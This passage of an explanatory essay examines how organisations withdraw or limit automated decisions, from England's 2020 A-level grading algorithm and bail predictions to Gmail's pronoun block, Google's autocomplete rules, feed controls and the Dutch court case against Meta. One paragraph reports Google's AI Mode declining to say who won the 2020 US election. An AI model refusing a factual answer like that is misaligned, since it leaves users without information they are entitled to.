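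Repair would have been difficult in the time available, because universities were already filling their places. Ofqual had planned one repair, which was to let people correct the algorithm's odd results on appeal. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* (2020), its chair, Roger Taylor, said the regulator had worried about bright students at schools with poor past results. It thought this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but could not tell in advance which ones needed changing. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) calls appeals essential for such students. The withdrawal came before Ofqual could use them, so nobody knows how well the algorithm and the appeals would have worked together.

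Taylor also argued that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, because students would not accept a lower grade without the chance to earn a higher one in an exam. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models, which supports his argument. But a regulator has an interest in saying that no design could have worked. The teachers' grades also gave students no chance to earn a higher grade in an exam. The public may have accepted them partly because teachers knew the students' work, and partly because hardly anyone's grade went down.

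The fallback also caused large errors. Tes (2020), an education magazine, reported that 38.1% of entries received an A or above. The table compares that share across types of school, using Ofqual's figures. Academies are state-funded schools and the largest group, independent schools charge fees, and sixth form colleges are mostly large state colleges for students over 16.

| Share of entries at A or above | 2019 exams | Algorithm, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
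|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Academies | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Independent schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

The algorithm had already favoured independent schools, because their small classes more often kept their teachers' generous grades. Withdrawing it increased their lead over sixth form colleges at grade A or above from 26.7 to 28.9 percentage points. Independent schools have more students close to an A, which explains part of the increase without any favouritism. At grade C or above, the colleges improved more on their 2019 results than independent schools did.

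Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, compared the teachers' grades with exam results from the two previous years. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average but otherwise followed similar patterns, and Stratton and colleagues found no substantial new bias for or against particular groups. They could not determine how often teachers were wrong about individual students, because nobody sat the exams, and the algorithm's errors cannot be counted for the same reason. The value of $e_f$ in the formula for the cost of removal is therefore unknown for these grades.

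The comparison should also give different errors different weights. A student whose grade is too low may lose a university place and knows it, while the harm done by grades that are too high is harder to see. According to *UCAS results day*, by TASO, a British centre that studies access to higher education, most universities kept their usual offers, so more students met them. *University admissions during a pandemic* found that students from schools that inflated grades more were more likely to get into their first choice, which put students whose teachers had graded strictly at a disadvantage. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* reports that teachers' grades helped private school students disproportionately but also improved the chances of disadvantaged applicants.

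### Judges and bail

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant or hold them until trial. The decision depends heavily on a prediction of whether the defendant will return to court or commit a crime in the meantime. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with those a machine-learning model would have made.

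The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which summarises the 2017 working paper, reports that using the model's predictions instead of judges' decisions to choose whom to detain could cut failures to appear by 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, or detain 42% fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. If this is right, an owner who returned such decisions from a good model to judges would add a great deal of harm.

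These estimates of what would have happened are hard to make. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the data show what released defendants did but not what detained defendants would have done. When a judge jails someone who would have returned to court, nobody learns that it was a mistake. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025) describes the same problem with a bank that refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. It adds that people may become too harsh because only their lenient mistakes are visible.

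When staff take over decisions from a model, a fall in bad outcomes can mislead the owner. Suppose a bank replaces its lending model with loan officers, and the share of borrowers who fail to repay falls. The officers may be better judges of risk, or they may be refusing many more people who would have repaid. To find out which, the bank has to compare the officers with the model at the same approval rate, much as the bail study compared the model with judges at the same release rate.

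### People, models, and the two together

The A-level algorithm and the bail model both predate today's AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled newer evidence from 420 papers on experiments in which people worked with generative AI. They express each result as $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it.

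In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.35$). The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mentioned earlier, found a somewhat smaller loss with mostly older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier loss disappeared when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant the loss was fading as the tools improved, but the new result makes this less likely.

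The average matters less to an owner than whether the person or the AI is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. The newer experiments suggest that the AI is now often better at decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two were about equal at creating things.

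*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Giving this decision to people instead of the AI would raise the error rate from 27% to 45%, or to only 31% if they could still see the AI's answer. So an owner who removes a decision for other reasons, such as wanting a person to answer for it, may add far fewer errors by keeping the model as an adviser.

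Splitting the work between people and AI may be better still. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task. They treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that split the work may have differed in other ways too.

Their evidence has several weaknesses. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied enormously between experiments. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments shrank the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of it by hand. These weaknesses don't reverse the main finding, but they make the average a poor guide to any single decision. An owner would learn more from testing people, the model and the two together on a few hundred of their own cases.

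The experiments also leave out much of what matters for the cropper and the parcels. Studies were included only if they scored people's performance, so most of the tasks are ones where someone other than the participant can judge the result. Whether a defendant will return to court is a fact, and a model with enough data may well predict it better than a judge. But where customers want their parcels left is mostly up to them. A model has to predict their preference, while they only have to avoid slips and haste. It is therefore reasonable to expect people to do better than a model when the right answer is their own preference, but risky to expect this when they also have to predict a fact.

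### The case for repairing first

Considering only one year and one attempt at repair often makes retraining look worse than it is. Suppose the delivery company can try again every four months, with an even chance each time, until a repair works. Retraining then costs about $384,000 over three years. Letting customers choose would match that cost only if they took about 13 seconds, compared with 24 seconds in the original example. This is because the company pays for the wait only until a repair succeeds, whereas customers spend time choosing every month. AI has been improving fast, so later attempts may have better odds, unless better predictions can't fix the problem, as with the group photos.

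Average times also hide how unevenly the work is divided. If four-fifths of the parcel customers need 10 seconds and the rest need 110, the average is still 30, but a fifth of the customers do almost three-quarters of the work. Those customers might use a screen reader or struggle with the app's language. The model spares them this work, and an owner who looks only at the average won't notice how much they lose when it is removed. A model's mistakes can also fall mostly on a few people, so the owner should break down both the work and the mistakes by group.

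Removing an automated decision can also cause harm. Even the sepsis model described earlier caught a third of cases. If a hospital switched it off without replacing it, some of those patients might get treatment later than they do now, unless staff would have noticed them anyway. A bank that stopped blocking payments would no longer strand honest customers abroad, but it would let every fraudulent payment through. Removal therefore has its own error rate, which the owner should estimate as carefully as the model's.

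### Removing a decision for a while

All three arguments are strongest against removing a decision permanently. The owner can instead remove it only while the engineers work on the model. In the 30-second example this costs $184,000, which is $8,000 less than leaving the faulty model in place during the repair. The saving is small, but it could grow because each customer who picks a spot gives the company an example of what people want, which it can use to train the next model. If these examples raised the repair's chance of success from 50% to 75%, the cost would fall to $162,000.

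Temporary removal makes sense only if the fallback is better than the faulty model, though it needn't be better than the repaired one. Removing the sepsis alerts wouldn't help unless staff could catch more patients without them. Removal might not have helped in the bail study either, where the people who would have taken over did worse than the model.

Some effects of a temporary removal are permanent. Exams returned in England in 2022, and the share of A-level entries at A or above was 28.2% in 2025, according to the Education Policy Institute (2025). But the students of 2020 kept their grades and the resulting university places, and Taylor warned that the next year's students would have to compete with them for the same opportunities. By contrast, a delivery company that finds customers choosing badly can restore its model the next day, and the errors will be limited to parcels already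 delivered.

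## Withdrawing only the predictions that go wrong

The delivery company either kept its model or withdrew it from every parcel. An owner can instead withdraw only the decisions that do harm, as the town council could with its pages about benefits. Text prediction offers several examples, partly because the fallback is simple. When the software suggests nothing, the user types the words.

### Gendered pronouns in Gmail

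Smart Compose, a feature of Google's email service Gmail, suggests how to finish a sentence while the user is typing it. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion or ignore it and carry on. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, explain how it works. Google trained a language model, which estimates how likely each possible next word is, on most of a collection of about 8 billion English emails. As the user types, the program builds several candidate phrases at once. At each step it extends every candidate with its likeliest next words and discards all but the best results. It then scores a phrase of $n$ words by, in effect, the average log probability of its words,

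$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},c),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th word and $c$ is the context, including the user's text so far, the subject line and the email they are answering. The user sees only the phrase with the highest score, and only if that score is above a threshold. Google sets the threshold according to how often it wants suggestions to appear.

A stereotype can easily pass the threshold because the score measures how common a phrase is. When a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" in January 2018, Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?", according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’ from its new AI tool*, a Reuters story published by Global News. Chen and colleagues found that it suggested "her" for a nurse.

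The Smart Compose team tried several workarounds, but product manager Paul Lambert said none was free of bias or worthwhile. The team eventually blocked every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, which affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something.

A simple example suggests why retraining was unpromising. Suppose 80% of the investors in people's emails are men, and nothing in the message reveals the investor's gender. A model that always suggests "him" is wrong 20% of the time, always about women. If Google retrained it to suggest each pronoun half the time, it would be wrong equally often about men and women, but its overall error rate would rise to 50%. The person writing the email knows the investor's gender, but the model can't learn it from other people's emails, however many it is trained on.

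The block also removes suggestions that involve no guessing. If someone has written that their sister arrives on Friday, "her" is a safe prediction. Google could have tried to block pronouns only where the text leaves the gender open, but it would have needed another model to recognise those cases, and that model would make mistakes too. The loss from the simpler rule was tiny. Smart Compose was saving users over a billion characters of typing a week. If the blocked suggestions were about as long as the others and accepted about as often, they would have saved roughly another 10 million characters a week, or about a third of a keystroke per year for each of Gmail's 1.5 billion users.

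Mashable reported that the block was already in place when Google launched Smart Compose in May 2018. Users therefore never saw the model suggest the pronouns, and Google removed a decision that the model had made only in testing. But Google also applied the block to Smart Reply, an older feature that suggests short replies to messages, and this changed a service people were already using.

### Two translations instead of one

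Google Translate had the same bias, but withholding the output was not a sensible fallback. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English translation usually has to supply a gender. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) explains that Translate used to render the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor", and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" as "she is a nurse". If Google had blocked gendered pronouns here as well, users would have received no translation of these sentences.

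From December 2018, Translate instead showed both versions of some sentences. One model detected Turkish sentences that left the gender open, which Johnson estimated made up about 10% of Turkish queries. The translation model then produced a feminine and a masculine version, and a final check compared them. If they differed in anything besides gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, Translate discarded the pair and showed a single translation as before. This was a repair, because software still translated the sentence, but it also returned the choice of gender to the user.

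The final check was so strict that only about 60% of eligible sentences got both versions. The other 40% got a single translation that could contain the same biased guess as before, with no sign that another reading existed. Google changed the method in 2020. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the new method, in which Translate first produced one translation and a second model then rewrote it with the other gender. Johnson counts a translation as biased if it picks a gender that the original leaves open. For Turkish, the first method had reduced biased translations by 60%, and the new one reduced them by 95%.

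The Gmail team could also have offered both "him" and "her", but most people would take longer to choose between them than to type three letters. Showing both makes more sense in translation, where many users could not have written either version themselves.

### Predictions about elections

Google's autocomplete also predicts the rest of a search query, based on common and trending searches and the user's language, location and past searches. In 2018, Google estimated that this reduced typing by about 25%. But someone who types "you can vote" and sees "you can vote by phone" may take the prediction for a fact.

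Two months before the US election of November 2020, Google tightened its rules for search predictions. It announced in *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News* that it would remove any that people could read as support for or opposition to a candidate or party, or as claims about how to vote or whether the election was secure. The rules covered both "you can vote by phone" and "you can't vote by phone", as well as "donate to" followed by the name of any party or candidate.

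One of the two predictions about phone voting must be true for any given voter, so the rule deliberately blocks correct information. In return, Google doesn't have to work out which one is true in every place that holds an election, and it is harder to accuse the company of taking sides. Google's David Graff acknowledged that the policy might catch some harmless predictions and said the company wanted to be "particularly conservative" about elections, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches*. Pandu Nayak, who led search quality, said the change would leave the vast majority of predictions "completely untouched", as Gizmodo reported. Both may be right, because a rule can remove very few predictions even if most of the ones it removes are harmless.

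Google's main defence of blocking predictions is that people can still type any query and see the results. This defence works when a user already has the query in mind, and it explains why Google accepts more mistakes in blocking predictions than it could in blocking search results. In October 2020, Google made the same argument about predictions involving people's names, where it said its systems are especially cautious and may block predictions that break no rule.

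The election rule was still in force in July 2026. Google's published policy also bars predictions about hazardous health claims, disparaging or sensitive terms attached to named people, and poorly supported accusations of serious wrongdoing. It allows exceptions, such as for historical or educational content and current events. When staff remove a prediction that the automatic filters missed, they also remove close variations of it.

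The defence may weaken as the search box changes. In 2018, Google insisted on calling autocomplete entries "predictions" rather than "suggestions" because they completed searches people already intended to make. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Google was adding a system to the search box that "goes beyond autocomplete" and helps users write complex questions. If Google removes a suggestion, people can still type a question they already had in mind, but not one they would have thought of only after seeing it suggested.

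### The missing predictions about Trump

On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. More than two weeks later, Google's autocomplete suggested Harry Truman but not Trump to people who typed "attempted assassination of tr". Many of them took this as an attempt to influence the election. ABC News' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) reports that posts making the claim, some by Trump and members of Congress, received more than a million likes and shares.

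Senator Roger Marshall wrote to Google to ask for an explanation, and Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, replied on 12 August. Google blocks predictions about hypothetical political violence against current figures, but allows them for historical figures such as Truman. The filter still treated an attempt on Trump's life as hypothetical after one took place on 13 July. Isakowitz conceded that the systems were out of date, and said Google had improved them for a range of predictions instead of adding Trump by hand.

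People had also noticed that "president donald" led to Donald Duck but not to Trump. Isakowitz blamed a separate bug that affected several past presidents from both parties, including Barack Obama.

Google had an interest in describing this as an accident. The search experts quoted by ABC News saw nothing suspicious, but two of them said that bias would be extremely difficult to prove from outside the company. The same difficulty makes it hard for Google to prove its innocence. The problem also affected Obama's name, which is some evidence for the company's account, since a plan to hide Trump would have had no reason to include Obama. Still, a rule that Google wrote for all current politicians hid the biggest news about one candidate during a campaign, and people who distrusted the company could not see the rule being applied.

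Something similar happened in October 2026 with AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. It named the winners of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, but when people asked about 2020 it told them to consult the official results. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports Google's explanation that it checks answers about recent elections against news coverage and answers about older ones against historical records, and that a "technical gap" affected 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. Google fixed the problem within about a day. *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) notes that AI Mode did name the winner for people who connected through other countries, which Google did not explain, and argues that nobody outside the company can tell a glitch from a decision.

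In both episodes, users found the gap by changing one detail of a query, such as Trump to Truman or 2020 to 2024. Google could have run the same comparison first. An owner who blocks a category can keep a list of queries that differ only in the name, party or year, and check whether the system treats any of them differently. The owner can also note what event would make each block obsolete. It is easy to foresee, for example, that an actual assassination attempt would make a block on predictions about hypothetical ones obsolete.

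Google's defence of autocomplete also applies less well to AI Mode. People can finish typing a query without a prediction, but if they ask AI Mode a complete question and get no answer, they have to look elsewhere.

### Withdrawing a prediction that feeds a ranking

In all of these cases, the user would have seen the blocked prediction. Facebook instead cut back a prediction that helped decide which posts users saw, but that was never shown to them.

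Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* uses internal company documents to describe a 2018 change to how Facebook ranked posts in its feed. The company wanted more of what it called meaningful social interactions, and measured its success in points, with 1 for a like and 30 for a significant comment. One part of the new ranking moved a post up if a model predicted that people would comment on it or reshare it as it spread from user to user. Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts.

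Early tests showed that false content spread less when Facebook reduced the weight of this prediction for posts about civic matters and health. The company made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the effect. Software still ranked every post using the rest of the formula, so withdrawing a prediction here was a way of repairing the ranking. Users would not have noticed a missing prediction or had to type anything in its place.

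The team then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing this but would not launch it if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the interactions the company was trying to increase. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

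Facebook gave up less by limiting the change to civic and health posts, but this probably left much of the problem in place. In 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded junk science, gross images, and posts that set people arguing about race. Gross images fall outside both categories, and if the prediction helped posts because they provoked people, it would have kept doing so on every other topic. Facebook could have dealt with those posts by reducing the prediction's influence on all posts, without switching off the whole ranking.

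### Deciding what to block

An owner can define the blocked set by words or by meaning. A list of pronouns is easy to apply, and anyone can check whether it worked. "A claim about the integrity of the electoral process" is closer to what Google is worried about, but a model or a person has to interpret it, and their interpretations will sometimes differ. In either case, the owner has to choose how much to block.

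Suppose a search engine produces a million predictions, of which 2,000 are harmful. Its owner is considering two blocks, with the following invented results.

| | Narrow block | Broad block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful predictions blocked | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Harmless predictions blocked | 300 | 18,100 |
| Share of all predictions blocked | 0.15% | 2% |
| Share of blocked predictions that were harmless | 20% | 90.5% |

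The broad block stops another 700 harmful predictions, but also another 17,800 harmless ones. It is worthwhile if showing one harmful prediction is at least 25 times as bad as losing a harmless one. That is easy to believe if the user only has to type a few more letters, but much harder if the software is withholding answers.

An owner could truthfully report that the broad block affected 2% of predictions without disclosing that nine in ten of those predictions were harmless. The figure for Smart Compose, under 1%, also doesn't show how many of the affected predictions were harmless.

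Wrongly blocked cases are fairly easy to count, because the owner has a record of everything the filter stopped. Reviewers can judge a random sample of a few hundred. An even better method for text prediction is to keep generating the blocked suggestions without showing them, and count how often the user then types the same words. Chen and colleagues already tested their models by comparing predicted phrases with what people had written, so the Gmail team could have measured the loss from the pronoun block in much the same way. A match would show that the suggestion would have saved some typing, but not that it was free of stereotypes.

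Harmful predictions that get through are harder to find. After the narrow block, 800 of them would remain among nearly a million, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none. Searching where harmful predictions are likely is more efficient. Global News describes a Google team that looked for embarrassing predictions by thinking like hackers or journalists. Staff outside the United States looked for local problems.

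Users can help identify bad predictions that are shown, but not good ones that are blocked. Google lets people report an autocomplete prediction by pressing on it, which they can't do if the prediction is missing. People are even less likely to notice a missing suggestion in Gmail, because Smart Compose also suggests nothing whenever its score is too low, so a blocked pronoun looks like any other pause. Google had been blocking pronouns for six months before the press covered it in November 2018, in stories such as *Google removes pronouns from Gmail 'smart compose' feature* (Griffin, 2018). Users aren't annoyed by a block they don't notice, but the lack of complaints isn't evidence that the block is accurate.

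### When a block only hides the fault

The model still associated investors with men after Google blocked the pronouns. The block only stopped it from showing one sign of that association. For Smart Compose, this removed most of the harm, because the harm came from people reading the suggestions.

The same association can appear in words that are not on the list of banned words. Global News found that Google's and Apple's phone keyboards completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman", which a ban on gendered pronouns would not catch. Other languages have more ways to reveal a guess about gender. In French, which Smart Compose now also supports, a man writes that he is "ravi" to meet someone and a woman writes "ravie", so a program that suggests "ravi" has guessed the writer's gender without using a gendered pronoun. An owner can check for these guesses by typing the same sentence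 about an investor and a nurse and comparing all the suggestions. If the list keeps growing after each comparison, the owner should consider changing the model or withdrawing more of its suggestions.

Blocking words doesn't help if the harm doesn't depend on anyone seeing them. Suppose an investment firm uses a model to rank job applicants and write a short summary of each one. The model favours men, and its summaries of the strongest candidates keep saying "he". Banning pronouns would make the summaries look neutral and the bias harder for recruiters to spot, but the same people would get interviews. The firm would have to repair the ranking or stop using the model to rank applicants.

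## Returning a choice to users through controls and defaults

Google and Facebook decided for everyone which predictions to withdraw. An owner can also leave that decision to each user by adding a setting or a button. This works best where the right answer is the user's own preference, as with the parcels, and the owner doesn't have to define harm for millions of people. But a company can also add a setting that changes almost nothing and point to it when people complain.

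Suppose a music app uses a model to choose what plays after an album ends. Some listeners would rather have silence, so the owner adds a switch that stops the music there. The switch gives listeners the decision only if they can find it, the music stops when they use it, and their choice persists, including through updates. The default also must not undo the change by leaving the model on for everyone who never touches the switch.

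Modest failures on several tests can combine into a large one. Suppose a million listeners want silence, 30% of them find the switch, and 80% of those use it. If the switch works for 90% of the people who use it, and half of their settings remain after the next update, only 108,000 keep the silence they wanted. If silence were the default, all million would get it without doing anything, but listeners who liked the continuous music would have to look for the switch.

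### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

A button for asking a feed to stop showing something is harder to assess than a switch, because the feed's designers decide how much weight to give the user's request. *Does This Button Work?*, by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reports a 2022 test of YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers.

In the experiment described in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. For four randomly assigned groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". For a control group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones the volunteer had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of about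 40,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest.

All four signals helped a little. Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Without any signal, about 2.3% of the pairs were too similar. If the same reductions applied to that figure, the most effective signal would cut unwanted recommendations from 23 in every 1,000 to 13, and the least effective to 20.

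Mozilla judged whether two videos were alike and did not ask volunteers whether they wanted the second one. Someone who rejects one horror video may be happy to see another, so the study may count some welcome recommendations as failures. "Don't recommend channel" mostly avoids this problem because its label makes clear which videos should stop appearing. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% among volunteers whose button sent that signal. The button therefore usually worked but sometimes failed, although a few volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search. An owner who wants people to trust a control should label it this precisely, so that anyone can check whether it works.

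A newer audit found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button works well but is hard to find. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated TikTok accounts on simulated phones. They copied one account's viewing history onto several others, so the copies started out alike and differed only in what they did next. In one test, the original account had watched cooking videos. Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching these videos, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no such history. But users can reach the button only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

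TikTok's button reduced cooking videos by 84%, while YouTube's button of the same name reduced them by 11%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The automated accounts marked every cooking video they were shown and never started showing interest in anything else. Real people are less consistent, and Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that people would get the same results.

The button's effect also didn't always last. Kaplan and colleagues ran fifteen experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts stopped using the button and began watching the topic again. In five experiments, these accounts then saw significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept using the button. For accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in eleven experiments.

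Whether a feed should bring back a blocked topic when someone starts watching it again depends on why they are watching. Someone who has taken up cooking again wants the videos back, but someone who is trying to give up gambling and watches betting videos for one bad evening probably doesn't. Viewing history alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a block that stayed in place until the user cancelled it would serve the second person better.

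### The right to a feed without profiling

EU law gives users of the largest platforms a stronger control than a feedback button. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. Article 27(3) requires platforms to make the choice directly and easily accessible where the ranked content appears, and Article 25 bans designs that manipulate users' choices. The law doesn't require the option without profiling to be the default, so a platform may keep profiling everyone who never changes the setting.

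The law also lets platforms decide what replaces the profile. When the rules took effect, The Star's *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (2023) reported that Meta would let people see posts only from accounts they followed, newest first. TikTok's "For You" feed would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Meta's option replaces the model with a fixed rule, while TikTok's still ranks videos but doesn't predict what the individual viewer wants.

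In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator about Meta's option, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and Bits of Freedom later sued in Amsterdam. Bits of Freedom (2025) objected that Meta had hidden the non-profiled feed behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The apps also went back to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened them.

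*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a full account of the case. On 2 October 2025, the court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved around the app or closed it. Meta had in effect treated moving to another section as a decision to return to the profiled feed. The court found this implausible because users had deliberately chosen the non-profiled one. It also held that making people repeat their choice each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

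Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Part of the delay came from a suspension of the order until the end of December, which left users without the new control during the October elections that had made the case urgent.

Meta appealed, but it withdrew its substantive objections shortly before the hearing and argued mainly about urgency and deadlines. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March 2026 in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. The original penalty was €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million, so it would have stopped growing after 50 days. Bits of Freedom asked for a maximum of €100 million, and the court raised it to €10 million.

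The appeal court rejected a complaint about the small downward arrow that opens the choice of feeds on Instagram's iPhone app. It considered the symbol common enough for users to understand. An owner can test this, rather than just judge whether it is plausible, by asking a hundred users to switch feeds and counting how many manage it.

Neither court ruled on the features that users lost by switching, because Bits of Freedom had not tied a claim to them. This leaves a gap in the protection. The company that prefers the profiled feed also designs the alternative, and if the alternative is a worse product, people may not switch to it even when the control is easy to find, works as described and keeps their choice.

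Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. Meta has also announced separate proceedings on whether it broke the Digital Services Act. Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU. Bits of Freedom (2026) points out that, for now, the orders apply only in the Netherlands. As of July 2026, the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3).

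### Checking that a control works

In August 2026, the group concluded that Meta appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes how hard this was to establish. Meta introduced the change in stages, and at least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others had the new one. Meta also regularly shows different versions of a screen to different users to see which works best. When testers found the wrong screen, they couldn't tell whether the cause was an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply.

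Professional auditors had viewed Meta's earlier design more favourably. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova et al., 2026) examines the first audits required by the Digital Services Act, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram inspected the services and found the choice of feed "directly and easily accessible". The interface may have changed before the court found otherwise in October 2025. Still, inspecting a menu shows only that the option exists. To test whether the choice persists, someone has to select it, close the app and check again later.

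TikTok's auditors were more cautious, saying they could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether choosing an option had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period. An outside tester would also struggle, since a feed without profiling is hard to recognise from the videos alone. An owner can help by publishing what information the alternative feed may use, such as the user's location, and by letting testers compare that feed across accounts with very different histories.

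### How many people use a control

Companies know how often people use their controls but seldom publish the figures. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects some from internal documents and expert reports that surfaced in US lawsuits against Meta and TikTok.

| Control | On by default | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's daily screen-time limit | Yes | 77% to 91% |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | No | About 1.5% |
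| TikTok's sleep reminders | No | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Instagram's "Take a Break" | No | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram's parental supervision | No | 0.38% of young US users |
| Instagram's "Not Interested" button | Not applicable | 0.029% |

Most of these figures come from the plaintiffs' experts, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. The rows also cover different people and periods. But the difference between TikTok's default limit and the tools that users must turn on is far too large for those problems to explain.

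Low take-up can mean that people can't find a control or that they don't want it. Lack of interest is unlikely to be the main reason for low use of TikTok's screen-time tools. Between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the expert report, told the company they wanted more of these tools, but only 37% knew they existed. One expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Mozilla's YouTube experiment also suggests that effort matters. Volunteers with Mozilla's one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those with only YouTube's own menus. A few people sent so much feedback that the difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla left out the heaviest users, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

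High take-up doesn't prove that a control does much, because a company can safely turn a control on for everyone once it has made sure that little will change. TikTok's leadership would accept screen-time tools only if they reduced use by no more than 5%. The heaviest tenth of teenage users spent over four hours a day on the app, so 5% of their use would be about 12 minutes. In TikTok's tests, the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

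There is less evidence about how many people use the feeds that Article 38 requires. The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* describes European take-up as modest but gives no number. In August 2025, the Commission was still looking for a contractor to help it learn how often people switch. The industry takes the low use as proof that people don't want such feeds, while The Next Web suggests that use may be low because platforms hide them well.

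Since January 2026, the Dutch ruling has given users in the Netherlands an easier and more lasting control than Belgians have, with the same profiled default. If Meta published the share of users on the non-profiled feed in both countries before and after the change, the difference would show roughly how much of the low take-up came from the design. Publicity about the lawsuit may have encouraged some Dutch users to switch, so the comparison would be more reliable after the news had faded.

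Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, argues that people who switch away from the ranked feed get a worse one. He said in September 2026 that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as half, satisfaction also drops sharply, and brands and publishers crowd out other posts. Lower engagement doesn't show that users are worse off, since some people want to spend less time on Instagram. The drop in satisfaction is better evidence, though the company chose both the measure and the alternative feed. Experiments on chronological feeds have tried to measure their effects on people more directly.

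### The ChatGPT model router

In August 2025, OpenAI stopped letting ChatGPT's users choose which kind of model answered their questions, and four months later it gave that choice back to some of them. Its growing menu had included models that answered at once and reasoning models that worked through a problem first, which gave better answers to hard questions but took longer and cost more. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it added a router, a program that analyzed each question and selected which kind of model would answer it.

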